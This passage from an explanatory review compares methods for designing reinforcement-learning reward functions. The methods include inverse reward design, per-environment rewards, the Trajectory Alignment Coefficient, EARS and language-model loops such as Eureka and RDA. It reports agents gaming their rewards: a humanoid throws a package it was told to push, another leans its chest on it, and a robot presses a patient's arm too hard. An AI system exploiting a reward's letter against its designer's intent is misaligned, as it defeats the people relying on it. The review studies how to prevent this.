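| Avoid grass, lava is harmless | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| Avoid grass, lava is ruinous | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| Grass is fine, lava is harmless | 8 | 9 | 27% |
| Grass is fine, lava is ruinous | 8 | 9 | 27% |

If all four are equally likely at first and she writes the penalty, the probability that she wants to avoid grass rises from 50% to 77%, or to 95% with β = 3. The probability that lava is ruinous stays at 50% however skilled she is, because neither route crosses lava.

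The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. If the true reward for lava is equally likely to be 10 or −10, the average is zero, and a robot that maximises the average will drive through it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, the robot instead samples possible true rewards and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward. In their trials, this was more reliable when the robot worked out the worst case separately at each step than when it did so once for the whole route.

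They tested the method on small grid maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and a reward function fitted to them, with nothing that explicitly marked lava. It did worse when the software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classification made it harder to work out which true rewards fitted the robot's behaviour in training. A robot that took the written reward literally also did worse with this classification, because the software sometimes mistook lava for a target.

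A cautious robot of this kind avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would want it to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer instead. They chose the written rewards themselves, so the experiments don't show how the method copes with the mistakes people actually make.

The Hungry Thirsty study suggests that inverse reward design would miss many designers' mistakes. The method can correct a reward function that fails somewhere new, but not one that already fails in training, because it assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour there. In one approximation, the robot treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it herself. Participant P25's reward function made it best to drink forever in some of the layouts it was meant for, so the method would take endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted.

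### One reward function for each environment

Designers often find that a change of weights fixes the robot's behaviour in one place and spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment. The program then treats each one as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the probabilities:

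P(true reward | all written rewards) ∝ P(true reward) × P(written reward 1 | true reward) × P(written reward 2 | true reward) × …

The robot uses the average of the resulting distribution as its reward function. For the delivery robot, the designer might first balance speed against bumps on a floor full of people, then speed against spills on a floor with a wet corridor, without setting all the weights at once.

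Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to set reward weights with sliders for five grid maps, and another 60 to do the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and body, a vase and a table. Each participant designed both a separate reward function for each environment and a single one for all of them. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate functions took 51% less time and reduced regret, the value lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 70% in new environments. Separate rewards still did better when the researchers applied the probability calculation to the single reward too, so the calculation does not explain all of the gain.

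In follow-up studies with 240 more people, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains on a map, the trade-off was easy with or without the method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the full problem. The method clearly saved time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which few combinations of weights produced the right path took people longer but also revealed more about the true weights.

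The participants could see the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to reproduce it. Real designers must also decide what the robot should do, and the studies left that step out. The formula also assumes that the errors in the separate rewards are independent. If a designer has the same false belief in three environments, and each written reward makes the wrong conclusion three times as likely as the right one, the program calculates that the wrong conclusion is 27 times as likely.

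The formula also allows several designers to write one reward each, so that their individual mistakes could partly cancel out. This is only a proposal, since Ratner and colleagues tested single designers. The formula also assumes that all the designers want the same thing.

### Checking a reward function against a person's ranking

A designer can also look for mistakes before training by checking whether a reward function ranks examples of behaviour correctly, though only two of the 24 practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had done so. Muslimani and colleagues turn this check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks several trajectories, or gambles between them, and the program compares every pair with the order of their expected returns:

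coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

The table applies it to the car whose reward function made a 10% risk of a crash look better than staying parked.

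| Outcome, in the person's order | Return if a crash gives −50 | Return if a crash gives −100 | Return if only arriving counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful drive | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Certain crash | −50 | −100 | 0 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.67** | **1** | **0.55** |

With a crash at −50, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The wrong pair counts no more than the others, even though it determines whether a dangerous car leaves the garage. A score of 1 also shows only that the reward function orders the ranked examples correctly. If the person adds a drive with a 1% risk of a crash and ranks it just below staying parked, the second reward function gives it a return of 8.9, and the coefficient for that function drops from 1 to 0.8.

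Unlike several earlier measures, the coefficient doesn't require anyone to know the true reward function. For tasks that never end, Muslimani and colleagues prove that two harmless changes to a reward function, potential-based shaping and positive rescaling, leave the coefficient unchanged as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same states.

#### Tests with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. When they saw only the reward functions and a ranked list of 12 trajectories, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches an expert's, they did so 93% of the time and found the work less demanding. But the researchers generated the "expert"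 ranking from the same task metric they used to judge the trained agents. A real expert's ranking would be less reliable and would take time to produce.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners chose eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each pair. All the participants saw the return that their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

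Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20% of the time in the other group. The difference was barely statistically significant. The reported spread implies that one of the five people without the coefficient wrote a nearly perfect reward function and the other four wrote functions that almost never worked, so a single participant could have changed the result considerably. Even people who saw the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, and their reward functions did much worse than the game's own, which produced a landing on the pad every time.

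#### Letting a program raise the score

The 2026 paper therefore also has a program fit the reward function. A program can't easily improve a count of correct pairs by small steps, because the count doesn't change until a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply.

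Cross-entropy, the usual method, keeps a large gradient on any pair that the reward function ranks opposite to its label by a wide margin. With α = 1 and a return gap of 5 in the wrong direction, its gradient is about 0.99, while Soft-TAC's is about 0.0002. The smaller gradient stops a few mistaken labels from dominating training. But it is just as small when the label is correct and the reward function hasn't learned it yet, so Soft-TAC may also fail to learn a comparison that matters.

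| Task | Measure | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (racing game) | Lap time | 277.7 s | 270.7 s | 276.0 s |

Soft-TAC had a better average than cross-entropy in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only in the racing game, where a program generated the preferences from lap times. In the other three tasks, people supplied the preferences, and the learned rewards performed much worse than the ones that came with the task.

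### From goals to weights

The coefficient can show that a reward function is wrong, but the designer still has to work out what to put in it. Shi and Knox propose a procedure in which the designer first lists the goals, then keeps asking why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so a single measure of time can replace them.

After finding measurable substitutes for the remaining goals, the designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which and assigns each a measurement cost. A quantity is covered if the reward function includes it or if everything that causes it is covered. Suppose the delivery robot's repair bill depends only on bumps and brake wear. If measuring the bill costs 5 and measuring the two causes costs 1 and 2, the designer should include the causes instead of the bill. A standard algorithm quickly finds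 the lowest-cost set, and using this set avoids the double counting that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. Replacing a quantity with its causes is safe only if the diagram is complete. If the bill also depends on dents from lift doors, the reward function now ignores them.

The last step is to find the weights by asking the robot's owner to choose between invented trips. One delivery might be 32 minutes late, while the other arrives on time but with a bump. If she chooses the late one, a bump must be worse for her than 32 minutes of delay. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so six answers narrow a range of 64 minutes to one minute. With more than two terms, each answer rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

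Three questions of this kind would narrow the range for the crash penalty from between 3,000 and 511,000 to a range whose ends differ by a factor of two. But the first question would be whether a car that crashes once every 39,000 kilometres is better than no car, and people may have no settled answer.

Shi and Knox note that the answers can never contradict one another, because the program asks only questions that the earlier answers leave open. If the owner misreads one question, the program permanently discards her true weights, and because no contradiction can follow, nothing reveals the mistake. Their work is only theoretical, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

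### Comparing outcomes that never happened

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) turns a similar idea into a working program called EARS. It suits tasks such as setting pandemic rules, where trying out bad policies to collect examples would be dangerous. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. Their conversation produces a short list of measurable features, such as the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the lockdown, with a likely range for each.

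The program then generates many pairs of outcomes by choosing random values within these ranges. It selects a pair whose ranking varies most among the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to keep the comparison simple. A person or a language model picks the better outcome, and the program updates the weights.

The researchers tested EARS on three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. They hid the true reward function, gave a language model a written description of that function's goals, and had the model choose between the invented outcomes. They mainly compared EARS with having a language model write the reward function directly from the same description. The table shows the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the resulting reward and the true one for the insulin task, averaged over three runs.

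| True reward | Description | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly health | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Mostly health | Very detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Mostly cost | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mostly cost | Very detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

For the health-based reward, a more detailed description didn't help the model that wrote the reward function directly. The same kind of model was much better at applying the description to one comparison at a time. EARS also did better in most of the other tests, but in one traffic test, writing the reward directly gave a better match.

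No people made any of the comparisons. In separate tests where comparisons were generated from the true reward function, EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 of them, far more than most experts would have the patience to make. Many of the invented outcomes are also physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge them sensibly. The researchers didn't train agents on the learned rewards, so the results cover how well a reward captures the goal but not how well agents learn from it.

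### Language models in the trial-and-error loop

Other systems keep the usual trial and error but have a language model do the work. Eureka, which appeared in 2023, repeats the following steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. The system trains an agent on each one.
3. It keeps the reward function whose agent scores best on the task metric.
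4. The model sees how each term of that reward function changed during training and writes improved versions.

Reward functions that look equally reasonable can give very different results. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a run in which a robot arm had to press a button. The agent trained with the best of the first eight reward functions succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

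Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that Eureka's numbers don't show how an agent succeeds. In their tests, Eureka taught a simulated humanoid to deliver a package by throwing it, although the instruction was to stand behind the package and push. Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into smaller tasks. A model that can interpret images then uses videos of each trained agent to score every smaller task from 0 to 1 and explain the score. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

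One agent leaned its chest against the package instead of using its hands. RDA detected this and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values. The agent could then earn that reward only by pushing with both hands.

| Reward function | Tabletop tasks: follows instruction | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: follows instruction | Humanoid tasks: success |
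|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The visual feedback seems to be the important part. In tests on two of the tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82. However, a language model also gave these scores. RDA's search had optimized for the judgments of another model from the same company, so the two models may miss the same errors. The search also takes a lot of compute, because RDA trains an agent on every reward function it tries.

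### Which parts of the loop help?

These systems are hard to compare because each came with its own tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 methods into a common framework and compares six of them on up to 21 robot tasks. All six used the same language models and learning algorithms. Five trained 40 agents per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained about a tenth as many.

A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. It keeps several separate populations of reward functions and creates new ones by altering or combining the good ones. RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another. CARD fell behind by less than expected given its small budget.

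The researchers then took 30 design choices and switched each on separately in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- saving the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking reward functions by the agents' success at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation.

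Showing the model the simulator's code, giving it tips on reward design and reporting each term of the reward separately had no clear benefit. With 30 tests, about one choice should appear to help by luck alone, so one of the four apparent benefits may not be real. Nine tasks are also too few to rule out small benefits in the other 26 tests.

The researchers next built their own method by starting from RDA and trying 24 combinations of choices on four tasks. They stopped when one beat RDA by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting method, ERA-U, makes five simple changes to RDA, such as having the model explain its design before writing code and keeping the current best reward function until another beats it. A second version, ERA-S, ranks reward functions by the benchmark's own measures instead of a language model's judgement.

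ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development. ERA-U's searches did not use the benchmark score, although the researchers had used that score to choose its design. However, one of the older methods had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks on which the methods performed differently.

Repeated revision didn't bring the reward functions closer to the ones human experts wrote for the benchmarks. On the ten tabletop tasks, the distance between them fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. Reward functions closer to the experts' didn't train better agents either. This fits the theory of optimal rewards, in which the best reward for training an agent can differ from the one that defines success. Repeated revision is a search for such a reward,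 so it depends on the score that guides it.

### Do the mistakes disappear or move?

People still supply the test environments, the comparisons, the task description or the score. Asking them to judge something different can reduce mistakes if they can judge it more accurately. The supervisor who mixed up two switches would reward pressing the wrong one, but she would choose correctly between the safe and unsafe states, because that comparison doesn't depend on her beliefs about what causes them.

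Judging a trained agent's behaviour by watching it also seems easier than predicting it from numbers. Two of the researchers behind *A Bird's-Eye View* rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task and at 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. Both knew the tasks better than most people would.

Videos can also mislead raters. In tasks where a robot assists a patient, the raters gave an average completion score of 0.45, while the benchmark's score was 0.24. They often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. On the humanoid tasks, they gave 0.10 and the benchmark's score was 0.33, because its reward function gives credit for upright forward movement that neither rater considered walking or crawling. The raters' scores were probably too high on the patient tasks, and the benchmark's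 were probably too high on the humanoid tasks. A designer who relied on only one of the two measures would have missed one of these errors.

Language models that judge videos can also be less accurate than people when agents perform well. The model in this study was about as accurate as the human raters on poor agents. On the best agents, its scores differed from the benchmark's by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people, although the samples were small. Systems such as RDA and ERA-U may therefore get less reliable feedback as their agents become good. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the researchers discovered only when people looked at the videos. They also found inaccurate task descriptions.

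A second measure can help reveal a designer's mistake. The robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons scored well on the benchmark's main reward but badly on a separate one, which the benchmark's developers had based on human preferences. The two hand-written agents that hopped backwards or rocked in place had no second score that could have revealed the problem.

A second measure works only if it covers what the first left out. EARS takes its features from a conversation between language models, and Shi and Knox's procedure takes them from the designer's list of goals. If nobody thinks of the fire door, no feature will record its alarm, and the robot's owner will never be asked to compare a fast delivery that sets off the alarm with a slow one that doesn't.
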